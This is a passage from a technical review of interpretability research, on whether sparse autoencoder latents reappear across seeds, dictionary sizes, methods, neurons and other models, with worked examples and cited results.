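In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) matched latents between SAEs trained on different amounts of text and had a language model describe both latents in each pair. In one pair with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the first latent responded to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions, code and lists. In another with an average similarity above 0.8, both responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

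A latent's decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction, and its encoder determines when it is active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, therefore match encoders and decoders separately, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings pick the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits with three seeds. In one setting, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but fewer than 2% met the stricter rule.

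### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, and the two shared only 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%. They then trained seven more on Pythia, and about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the latents that didn't reappear had descriptions that scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer, often foreign, words. Someone who had trained only the first SAE might have reported the latent as a specific legal concept. The model may well represent such citations, but the latent's high score didn't indicate that another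 run would describe the activations without it.

Song and colleagues report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This is an average similarity, so it can't be compared directly with the 30%, which is a share of latents. They pair the latents of two dictionaries one-to-one, take the absolute cosine similarity of each pair's decoder directions, and average over all pairs. If 60% of latents have partners at a similarity of 0.98 and the rest have partners at 0.5, the average is 0.79 and the share above 0.7 is 60%. If every latent has a partner at 0.69, the average only falls to 0.69, but the share falls to zero.

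The experiments differed in other ways too. The Llama dictionary was eight times as large, and Paulo and Belrose's rule also covers the encoder. Song and colleagues tried a range of settings for each type of SAE and reported the most consistent one. Their result is good evidence that careful tuning improves consistency, but it doesn't mean 80% of latents reappear after retraining.

Similarity can also depend on how often a latent is active. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, latents active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners, while the most frequent group averaged 0.96. A mediocre match may be normal for a rare latent, so a rare candidate should be compared with others of similar frequency.

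A latent can also fail to reappear because the dictionary has more latents than there are concepts. Song and colleagues planted 80 concepts and trained SAEs with 160 latents. On average, a planted direction had a latent with a similarity of 0.95 to it, but the latents of two separate runs matched each other at only 0.77. With spare latents, several can fit the same concept, and each run learns a different set.

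Agreement across seeds also depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found the same on GPT-2. But Song and colleagues ranked TopK among the most consistent, partly because their L1 dictionaries contained many latents that were almost never active and matched poorly.

The dictionary that is most stable across seeds isn't always the best description of the model. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained some SAEs to preserve GPT-2's output instead of reconstructing its activations. These SAEs preserved the model's predictions as well as standard ones did, with 28 active latents per token instead of 69. But their latents differed greatly between seeds, while those of the standard SAEs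 were similar. Adding a penalty for changing the activations in later layers made the new SAEs consistent too, but they then used about nine more active latents per token.

### What stable and unstable latents respond to

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes the largest seed study, in which researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. They took one SAE as the reference and looked for each of its latents in the other 95. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were near that average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. The researchers call these groups stable and unstable.

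Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they mostly responded to spelling and formatting. Typical descriptions were words beginning with "Tro" or containing "cran". Stable latents more often responded to reflexive pronouns, the phrase "no longer", or words about peace and calm, for example. Among latents with reasonably good descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given some labelled examples, GPT-5 could use the descriptions alone to identify which group a latent belonged to 88% of the time.

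To compare the importance of stable and unstable latents, the researchers removed random sets of each from the reconstruction and passed the result through the rest of GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one to compensate for the unstable latents' lower activity. Even so, removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Because the researchers removed latents in groups, a particular unstable latent could still matter a great deal on the few texts where it is active.

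As the researchers increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Checking whether a feature reappears after retraining therefore catches a failure that interpretability scores can miss, and is one of the more useful tests for a candidate concept without labels.

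### When the unit to report is a subspace

An unstable latent can belong to a stable group, because two runs can find the same space but divide it along different axes. Suppose a candidate has the direction (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), and a rerun finds the same three-dimensional space but returns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) instead. The candidate's similarity with each new latent is 0.58, so it fails at a threshold of 0.7. But adding the three new latents at equal strength reproduces its direction exactly.

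*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents accounted for another run's unstable latents nearly as well as for their own. The paper's synthetic test, mentioned earlier, showed the same pattern. The 80 planted concepts that pointed in general directions reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 that shared a single plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25.

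A candidate like this should be reported as a subspace. In the earlier example of apologies that shift the blame, the claim would change from "the model has a latent for blame-shifting apologies" to "activations on apologies vary within this three-dimensional space". The second claim leaves open whether the model represents blame-shifting as a category. One run may have placed an axis along blame-shifting by chance, in which case the name would describe the axis rather than anything in the model.

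A claim about a subspace should also state the subspace's size, because large subspaces are easy to reproduce. By one measure of dimensionality, GPT-2's unstable latents filled the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions. A space that large contains about 60% of a random direction's squared length, so a candidate lying mostly inside it is very weak evidence. Three latents that account for 90% of a candidate's squared length are much better evidence, because the best three of 16,384 random directions would be expected to account for only about 6%.

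Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a reason to expect different axes from different seeds. They studied concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, temperature and the year, in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for each concept lie roughly on a curved surface, or manifold. As with the circle discussed earlier, an SAE can span this surface with a few latents or cover it in patches with many, and the arrangement can vary between seeds and still be valid.

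Their SAEs did a mixture of the two. Most represented years using some latents that followed the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, and others that followed the decade. Someone who looked only at a last-digit latent might report a strange concept linking 1953, 1963 and 1973, when it is just part of a description of the date that also includes the decade latents.

To find such groups without labels, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents were active together. Decoder similarity worked badly, since latents that span a space can be at right angles to each other. Instead they set sᵢ to 1 when latent *i* is active and −1 when it isn't, and fitted the model

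probability of a pattern ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often a latent is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents once the others are taken into account. Latents that jointly span a space tend to have positive links. Latents that cover separate patches exclude one another, so their links are negative. A strong link of either sign suggests that two latents belong together.

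On one SAE, this recovered the known groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, which tracked the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. The group as a whole is therefore a candidate for an unnamed concept, although scientists already have words for uncertainty. Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping after the fact as unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing. The obvious next check is to repeat the grouping with another seed.

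If researchers treat a latent that reappears as evidence for a concept, and a missing one as a sign only that the concept has several valid bases, no result could count against the concept. They should therefore choose the number of dimensions and the required overlap before looking at the reruns.

### Agreement that comes from the setup

Reruns are evidence only if they start from different weights. Suppose two runs start with the same random decoder direction, and each final direction still has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it. If training changed the direction in unrelated ways in the two runs, the final directions have a similarity of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. They pass the usual threshold even though the runs learned nothing in common.

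This seems to have happened with a published method. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) addressed the instability of SAEs on vision models by tying the decoder directions to representative points in the data, and reported more stable dictionaries. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes that stability to a shared decoder initialization and the design of the metric. It disputes only the stability claim and leaves open whether the method has other benefits. A simple precaution is to measure the similarity between runs both before and after training.

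Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. When latents from neighbouring layers of that collection match, some of the agreement may come from the shared seed.

Ghosh and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to compare SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs, the share of matching latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller token counts. The runs may have started from the same weights, because in two of the three example pairs the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. If so, independent runs might agree even less. Either way, the figures fit Liu's finding that dictionaries from different seeds can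 keep converging long after reconstruction levels off.

The percentage of shared latents can also rise because the dictionary has shrunk. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs trained on the small model Pythia-70M. Among the latents still in use, the percentage that were shared rose from under 2% to about 35%. But at one sparsity setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents were still in use. The number of shared latents there rose from at most about 330 to about 600, which is proportionally much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would have learned similar latents.

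### Changing the dictionary size

The researcher also chooses the dictionary's size, so a candidate that appears at only one size needs an explanation. Simple matching is less useful here because a larger dictionary may have split a latent, combined it with others or added something the smaller one missed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues developed a test called stitching to distinguish these cases. They applied it mainly to eight GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents.

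Leask and colleagues take a latent from the larger dictionary, add its contribution to the smaller dictionary's reconstruction and measure the error. If the smaller dictionary already represents the same thing, the reconstruction now contains it twice and the error rises. They call this kind a *reconstruction latent*. If the error falls, the latent has added something that was missing, and they call it a *novel latent*. The concept may still be familiar to people, since "novel" means only that the smaller dictionary lacked it.

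For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the 768-latent dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than at other times, while the larger dictionary's was only 0.29 higher. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the smaller dictionary. A candidate's absence from a small dictionary is therefore weak evidence that it is an artifact.

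Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used decoder similarity as a shortcut. On GPT-2, latents with no match above 0.7 usually reduced the error, and those with closer matches usually increased it. For two Gemma dictionaries, they used a threshold of 0.4. The threshold between novel and familiar latents thus depends on the model, and measuring the error directly is better for a single candidate.

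Some latents in the larger dictionaries were close to *several* latents in a smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations. To look for the parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. This SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each direction. It split the Einstein latent mentioned earlier, and it split a rugby latent into sport, words starting with R, Ireland and a few others. They then gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and had it pick that latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

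The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of a similar size, so a strange latent in a large dictionary may be a mixture of familiar latents from a smaller one. Checking for such a mixture is a useful test of whether a candidate is new. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so whatever is new about a candidate could be in the part of its direction that the familiar latents don't explain.

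Size also affects how well latents survive a change of seed, and the effect isn't the same everywhere. Paulo and Belrose found less sharing in larger dictionaries on Pythia-160M. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measured the unstable share at three sizes in several models:

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
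| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Researchers can't assume that a reappearance rate measured at one layer and dictionary size applies at another. For a serious candidate, they should repeat the seed test with a smaller and a larger dictionary. If the latent disappears, they should use stitching to find out what happened to it.

### Why a stable latent can still be an artifact

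Changing the seed leaves the text, the training objective and the type of SAE the same. If the objective favours a wrong decomposition, every run can learn it. In the earlier hedging example, the lowest error came from a latent tilted by 13 degrees. A well-trained SAE should end up near that tilt whatever its starting weights, so the distorted latent would have a reappearance rate close to 1. Absorption can be just as repeatable, because it also lowers the loss in every run. Changing the dictionary size may expose these faults, but the method still relies on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions.

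Principal component analysis is perfectly stable, but its components need not be the model's concepts. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. It has no random starting weights, so the same activations give the same components every time, apart from an arbitrary choice of sign.

Suppose a model represents two unrelated concepts, equally common and equally strong, along directions a and b that are 80 degrees apart. The first principal component points along a + b and the second along a − b. The first increases when either concept is present, and the second increases with one and decreases with the other. Neither component corresponds to a concept in the model, yet every rerun would find both. Braun and colleagues cite an experiment on real language models in which changing activations along SAE directions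 affected the output more than changing them along principal components.

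## Comparing different methods and the model's own neurons

An artifact that appears with every seed may still disappear when the researcher changes the method. If a clustering algorithm or a set of labelled examples leads to the same concept as an SAE, the SAE's sparsity penalty is less likely to have created it. This evidence is weaker when the methods have more in common, because two methods with the same fault can produce the same artifact.

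### When agreement is informative

The earlier hedging example shows how easily this can happen. A narrow SAE's latent tilts about 13 degrees from one concept towards a second that sometimes accompanies it. Principal component analysis has no sparsity penalty, but its first component tilts by 14 degrees on the same data. The two directions have a cosine similarity above 0.999, but both are wrong because both methods minimise squared error, which causes the tilt.

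Labels don't necessarily fix this. Suppose the researcher labels every input that contains the first concept, then subtracts the average activation of the other inputs from the average of the labelled ones. The second concept is present in a fifth of the labelled inputs and in none of the others, so the difference is (1, 0.2), which is tilted 11 degrees from the first concept's direction. Three methods now agree on a wrong direction. Of the four, only a regression that predicts the label from the activation finds the right one, because it can give the second concept zero weight.

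Judging an agreement between methods therefore requires knowing what each one assumes. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that an SAE assumes at least some concepts are overlapping directions. Other methods make different assumptions, but most can still share a fault with an SAE.

| Method | What it assumes | Fault it can share with an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | An MLP layer's output is a sum of a few directions, which the layer's input determines | Absorption, splitting and composition |
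| Non-negative matrix factorization | Activations are sums of a limited number of parts, in amounts that are never negative | Blending concepts that occur together, if it has too few parts |
| Principal component analysis | The important directions vary most and lie at right angles | Blending concepts that occur together |
| Clustering | Each activation belongs to one group | Composition, and cutting up continuous structure |
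| Supervised direction | A labelled property lies along one direction | Blending, if the direction is a difference of averages |

A transcoder is the method most similar to an SAE. Both are trained to use as few latents as possible, and merging "starts with S" into "short" reduces the number used in either one. If an SAE and a transcoder find the same pattern, that is some evidence that the layer computes the pattern instead of just passing it along, but it does little to rule out absorption.

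Clustering is close to an extreme version of an SAE, though the two methods look very different. The common k-means algorithm replaces each activation with the centre of its group, which amounts to using a dictionary with exactly one latent active at a fixed strength. It therefore can't represent a red triangle as red plus triangle. If an SAE and k-means both return "red triangle", their agreement is almost no evidence that the model treats red triangles as a category.

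Suppose, for illustration, that a second method finds a real concept 60% of the time. If it shares the SAE's fault and would return the artifact 50% of the time, a match multiplies the odds that the concept is real by only 1.2. If it would return the artifact just 2% of the time, a match multiplies the odds by 30. In the 2% case, a failure to match is weaker evidence than a match. It divides the odds by only about 2.5, because the method misses a real concept 40% of the time.

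SAEs can miss concepts that a model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared SAEs with supervised dictionaries on a task where GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For the supervised dictionaries, they used labels to assign a separate vector to each value of each relevant attribute, such as which name appears twice. These vectors reconstructed the activations well and gave good control over the model's answer. The SAEs also had interpretable latents for the task but controlled the answer less well. Sometimes a concept that affected the answer had no clear latent because a slightly stronger concept overshadowed it, and sometimes the SAE split a simple two-way distinction into many latents that were harder to interpret.

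That comparison was possible because people already knew which attributes the task required. For an unnamed concept, the labels would have to come from the SAE latent itself, so a supervised direction trained on them would agree with the latent almost by construction.

### How to match the results

Two methods can be compared by the cosine similarity of their directions, provided the directions represent the same thing. Suppose the model stores two concepts along directions a and b, 60 degrees apart. A regression for the first concept must not respond to the second, so its weights lie at right angles to b and 30 degrees from a. Their similarity with a is therefore only 0.87, even though the regression is correct. Researchers should compare regression weights with an SAE's encoder directions, not its decoder directions, and shouldn't expect two methods to match as closely as two seeds of the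 same method. In the spelling experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the main "starts with S" latent had a similarity of only about 0.6 with the supervised probe.

When the methods don't produce comparable directions, the researcher has to compare the inputs that activate each result. Suppose that out of 100,000 tokens, a latent is active on 200, a cluster contains 300, and 150 are in both. The overlap is 150 out of 350, or 0.43. By chance they would share fewer than one token on average, so the overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But it may come from the text. Two methods could both pick out "sorry" followed by "you" just because the phrase is common, and a random network might show the same overlap. To check for this, the researcher can repeat the comparison on paraphrases that keep the blame-shifting but change the wording.

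A third option is to compare effects on the output. The researcher removes each result's contribution in turn and checks whether the same next words become more or less likely. This can reveal a match that comparing inputs misses, as it did for one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Circuits made of neurons

A neuron is an unusually good comparison for a latent because no decomposition method produced it. Researchers don't choose a sparsity penalty, dictionary size or seed to get a neuron, so if a neuron does the same job as a latent, the SAE's training can't explain the match.

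Neurons are also special because of how an MLP layer works. The layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the choice of axes affects the result. ReLU, for example, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If you first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, you get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves alone, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Researchers call such axes a *privileged basis*. The layer then multiplies each neuron's activation by a fixed output vector and adds up the results:

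m = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

Here h₁ is the first neuron's activation, w₁ is its output vector, and m is the layer's output. The model adds m to the *residual stream*, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. Nothing acts on the individual numbers in m in the same way, so there is no special reason to expect each one to be meaningful.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons of neurons with SAEs had mistakenly used m instead of h, which made neurons look worse than they are. They compared h and m by looking for a *circuit*, a small set of components that accounts for a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviour was subject–verb agreement. For example, the model has to choose between "does" and "do" after "The athlete that the managers like".

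For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying two numbers: how much its activation changed within a pair, and how strongly such a change should affect the model's preference for the correct verb. They then kept the most important neurons, fixed the others at their average activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. If P is the model's preference for the correct verb, the main score is

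faithfulness = (P with only the circuit − P with nothing) / (P with the whole model − P with nothing)

"Nothing" means that every component is set to its average. A second score, completeness, replaces the first term with the preference that remains when only the circuit is set to its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If the preference for the right verb were 4.0 in the whole model, 3.8 with the circuit alone, 0.4 without the circuit, and 0 with nothing, faithfulness would be 0.95 and completeness would be 0.1.

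Using h instead of m made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating importance then closed the remaining gap with SAE latents, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers.

Arora and colleagues also used neurons to repeat a case study that other researchers had done with cross-layer transcoders. The questions name a city and ask for the capital of its state. Small groups of neurons corresponded to the intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. This agreement is informative because a transcoder's training objective can't have produced the steps found in the neurons. But US states are a familiar concept, and the researchers knew what to look for. A short list of important neurons also doesn't show that each one has a single meaning.

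### What a neuron responds to and what it adds

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) studied that question in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence seems to come from its strongest activations, so a description most needs to cover those.

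They then grouped each neuron's activations into *modes*. Two activations belong to the same mode if similar earlier components cause them and similar later components use them, even when the texts look different. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One exception was a neuron for Colorado, which had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Research agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons. A language model given a description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. Replacing a removed neuron with simulated activations reversed 73% of the recoverable damage.

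The 95% result is weaker than it sounds because the comparison was with random text, which rarely comes close to fitting a description. The modes are a stronger result, but grouping by role gives researchers more freedom to decide that two unlike texts belong together. Random directions are the right control, since the BERT annotators found patterns in them as often as in neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes. A neuron's modes support the neuron basis only to the extent that they are fewer or clearer than a random direction's.

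Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron's output vector is fixed, except that a negative activation reverses it. They interpreted these vectors with the J-lens, which estimates how a small change inside the model affects the words the model is likely to produce, averaged over many tokens. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

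One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to have two unrelated functions if we look only at its inputs, but its output shows a single function, because it adds "John" both times. The existing automated description was based only on the activating texts and didn't mention John.

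Whether "John" counts as one concept is debatable. The program and the evangelist share only a name, so the neuron mixes two concepts if we count meanings, but not if we count words. The 1% figure depends on choices like this and on the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some tokens contribute very noisy estimates to the J-lens's average, and their improved version filters out spurious words. Noise could make a neuron falsely appear to mix two concepts, or hide a real second concept.

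Shone and Dunlap also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which relate to the fact. So the neurons may be readable while the fact is spread across them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* also suggests this. Neurons were better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which can combine information from many neurons.

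### The car in the dog neurons

These results challenge a view that goes back to *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues. They studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. One of its neurons responded to cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. That neuron connected to several neurons in the next layer that responded mainly to dogs.

Olah and Cammarata, who found the circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing "car" in the dog neurons to save space. Suppose a dog activates one of five dog neurons at strength 1, while a car activates all five at 0.3. A later neuron could add the five activations, subtract 1.2 and replace any negative result with 0. A car would give 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, and a dog would give 0. Five neurons could then represent six concepts, as long as cars and dogs rarely appeared together. This became a standard example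 of superposition, which became the main reason for using SAEs.

Cammarata withdrew the example in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). The first half of the proposed circuit existed, but the second half, which would have recovered the car, did not, because nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons. Cammarata now attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition. This was the only such circuit in the 2020 article and the only one Cammarata ever saw, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

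This mistake matters for unnamed concepts. If cars activate a particular combination of dog neurons, that combination is in the activations, and a decomposition method could return it as a "car" latent. The latent would activate on the right images and score well, but no later neuron uses the combination, so the structure claim would be true and the use claim false. If the object had no name, we would have even less reason to doubt the latent.

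A second famous example was an InceptionV1 neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape found in both, according to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier...* (2026). On this view, the neuron detected one feature, but researchers had described it by the objects that contain the shape instead of the shape itself.

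Cammarata's essay also covers InceptionV1's last layer, where almost none of the neurons had seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames this on flaws in the architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the layer's neurons were easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs.

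A neuron that looks like a mixture of concepts is often the result of gradual growth. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron in the final model might call it a mixture, or invent an odd concept to cover everything it responds to. Checking earlier versions of the model would show how its responses developed.

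### Replies and counter-evidence

The 90% comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as one thing. In the news report on the essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives people outside the field an unrealistic impression, and said researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata has acknowledged that some people took the claims too far, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

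Hilton's objection and the 90% figure can both be true, just as a person can know what every word in a book means and still not follow the argument. But for a candidate concept, the relevant question is the narrower one of whether individual neurons have meanings.

The most detailed counter-evidence concerns sparsity. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the 2.9% rise in loss from the Goodfire study and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within it. These are the results for the dense models, which have no router:

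| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The *share* of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the number still rose steeply, because the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. The largest model needs about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers for a single token, which is too many for anyone to read through, even if every one had a clear meaning.

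The test may account for some of the increase, because larger models usually have a lower baseline loss, which makes a limit of 2.9% stricter in absolute terms. The results are also compatible with the claim that most neurons have one job, since a model that draws finer distinctions could need more neurons. But they do show that one sparse model can't be relied on to represent the others.

Even for that model, the result depends on which neurons you count. Goodfire made no changes to the shared expert, which processes every token. When the shared expert is included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, but ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

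inneratom-ai also asked why expert neurons seem so selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when k-means sorted the same tokens into groups in place of the router. Much of the apparent clarity there comes from sorting the tokens first. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

Older evidence from image models also favours combinations of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found that explanations based on neurons captured less of the network's function and were harder for people to understand. Cammarata might attribute this to an outdated architecture, as with InceptionV1, but nobody has shown that for AlexNet. For newer models,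 testingthewaters proposes judging whether an explanation is useful by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt.

### What this means for a concept known only through an SAE

Neurons can be the wrong units even when superposition doesn't explain why they respond to unrelated concepts. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes how such mixed responses can arise even though the network has plenty of room. For example, two neurons might represent two concepts along the directions (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). These directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both concepts. An SAE could separate the concepts even though someone reading individual neurons would fail to.

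The source of the SAE's activations also matters. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because too much interference would build up if it occurred everywhere, and partly because compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons add their output vectors to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so those vectors have to overlap. A residual-stream latent may combine neurons from many layers with information that attention has moved between tokens, so the lack of a matching neuron is weak evidence against the latent being genuine.

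For an SAE trained on an MLP layer's output, the check is more direct. If d is the candidate's decoder direction, the layer's contribution along it on any text is exactly

d · m = h₁(d · w₁) + h₂(d · w₂) + … + hₙ(d · wₙ)

The researcher can sort these terms to see which neurons contribute most. Suppose the terms for the blame-shifting apology latent add up to 3.0 on "I'm sorry you feel that way", and one neuron supplies 2.6 of that. The candidate is then largely that neuron, and the researcher can test the description on the neuron without the SAE. If the neuron is also active on "I'm sorry, you were right", it probably responds to the wording the two sentences share rather than to blame-shifting.

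If hundreds of neurons each contribute a little to the latent, it could be a concept that the model spreads across them or a combination that only the SAE assembled. A list of the neurons doesn't settle which, because Llama has more neurons per layer than output dimensions, so enough of them can rebuild almost any direction. A small set is more informative. If the neurons' output vectors were random, the ten nearest to a random direction would account for only about 3% of its squared length.

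The next step, missing from the car example, is to look for something that uses the combination. A later neuron whose input weights point along the candidate's direction much more closely than along random directions would be a good lead. The search also has to include attention, which can use a direction too. If the researcher finds nothing, the candidate is still a pattern in the activations, but there are no grounds yet for calling it a concept the model uses.

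## Looking for the same concept in other models

The tests so far all use a single model. If a separately trained model contains the same concept, the candidate is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. To look for the concept in a second model, the researcher can compare when the candidate and its possible counterparts are active, fit a map between the two activation spaces, or train one dictionary on both models. Directly comparing the two models' directions doesn't work, because each model has its own coordinates. One model may store a concept along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8), and the two may have different numbers of dimensions.

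### Correlating activity on shared texts

The simplest approach is to run both models on the same texts. If u is the candidate's activity on each token and v is the activity of a neuron or latent in the other model, their Pearson correlation is

r = average of (u − ū)(v − v̄) / (σᵤσᵥ)

where ū and v̄ are the averages and σᵤ and σᵥ are the standard deviations. Suppose the candidate's activity on five tokens is (0, 0, 4, 0, 1) and a neuron in the other model has (0, 0, 6, 2, 2). Their correlation is 0.94, even though the neuron's values are on a different scale. A second neuron, with (3, 0, 0, 2, 0), has a correlation of −0.51.

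The researcher keeps the highest correlation with any neuron in the other model, and the best of tens of thousands can look impressive by chance. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore subtract a baseline. They multiply each layer's neurons by a random matrix, which roughly rotates the layer's axes, and find the best match among the resulting mixtures:

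excess correlation = highest r with a neuron − highest r with a mixture

A candidate's excess correlation with another model is its highest correlation with any neuron in a layer, minus its highest correlation after a rotation mixes those neurons together. The final score is the average excess over the other models. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, which are uncorrelated and vary equally, and the candidate has a correlation of 0.9 with the first and 0 with the second. After a 45-degree rotation, its highest correlation with either mixture is 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.64, so the excess is 0.9 − 0.64 = 0.26.

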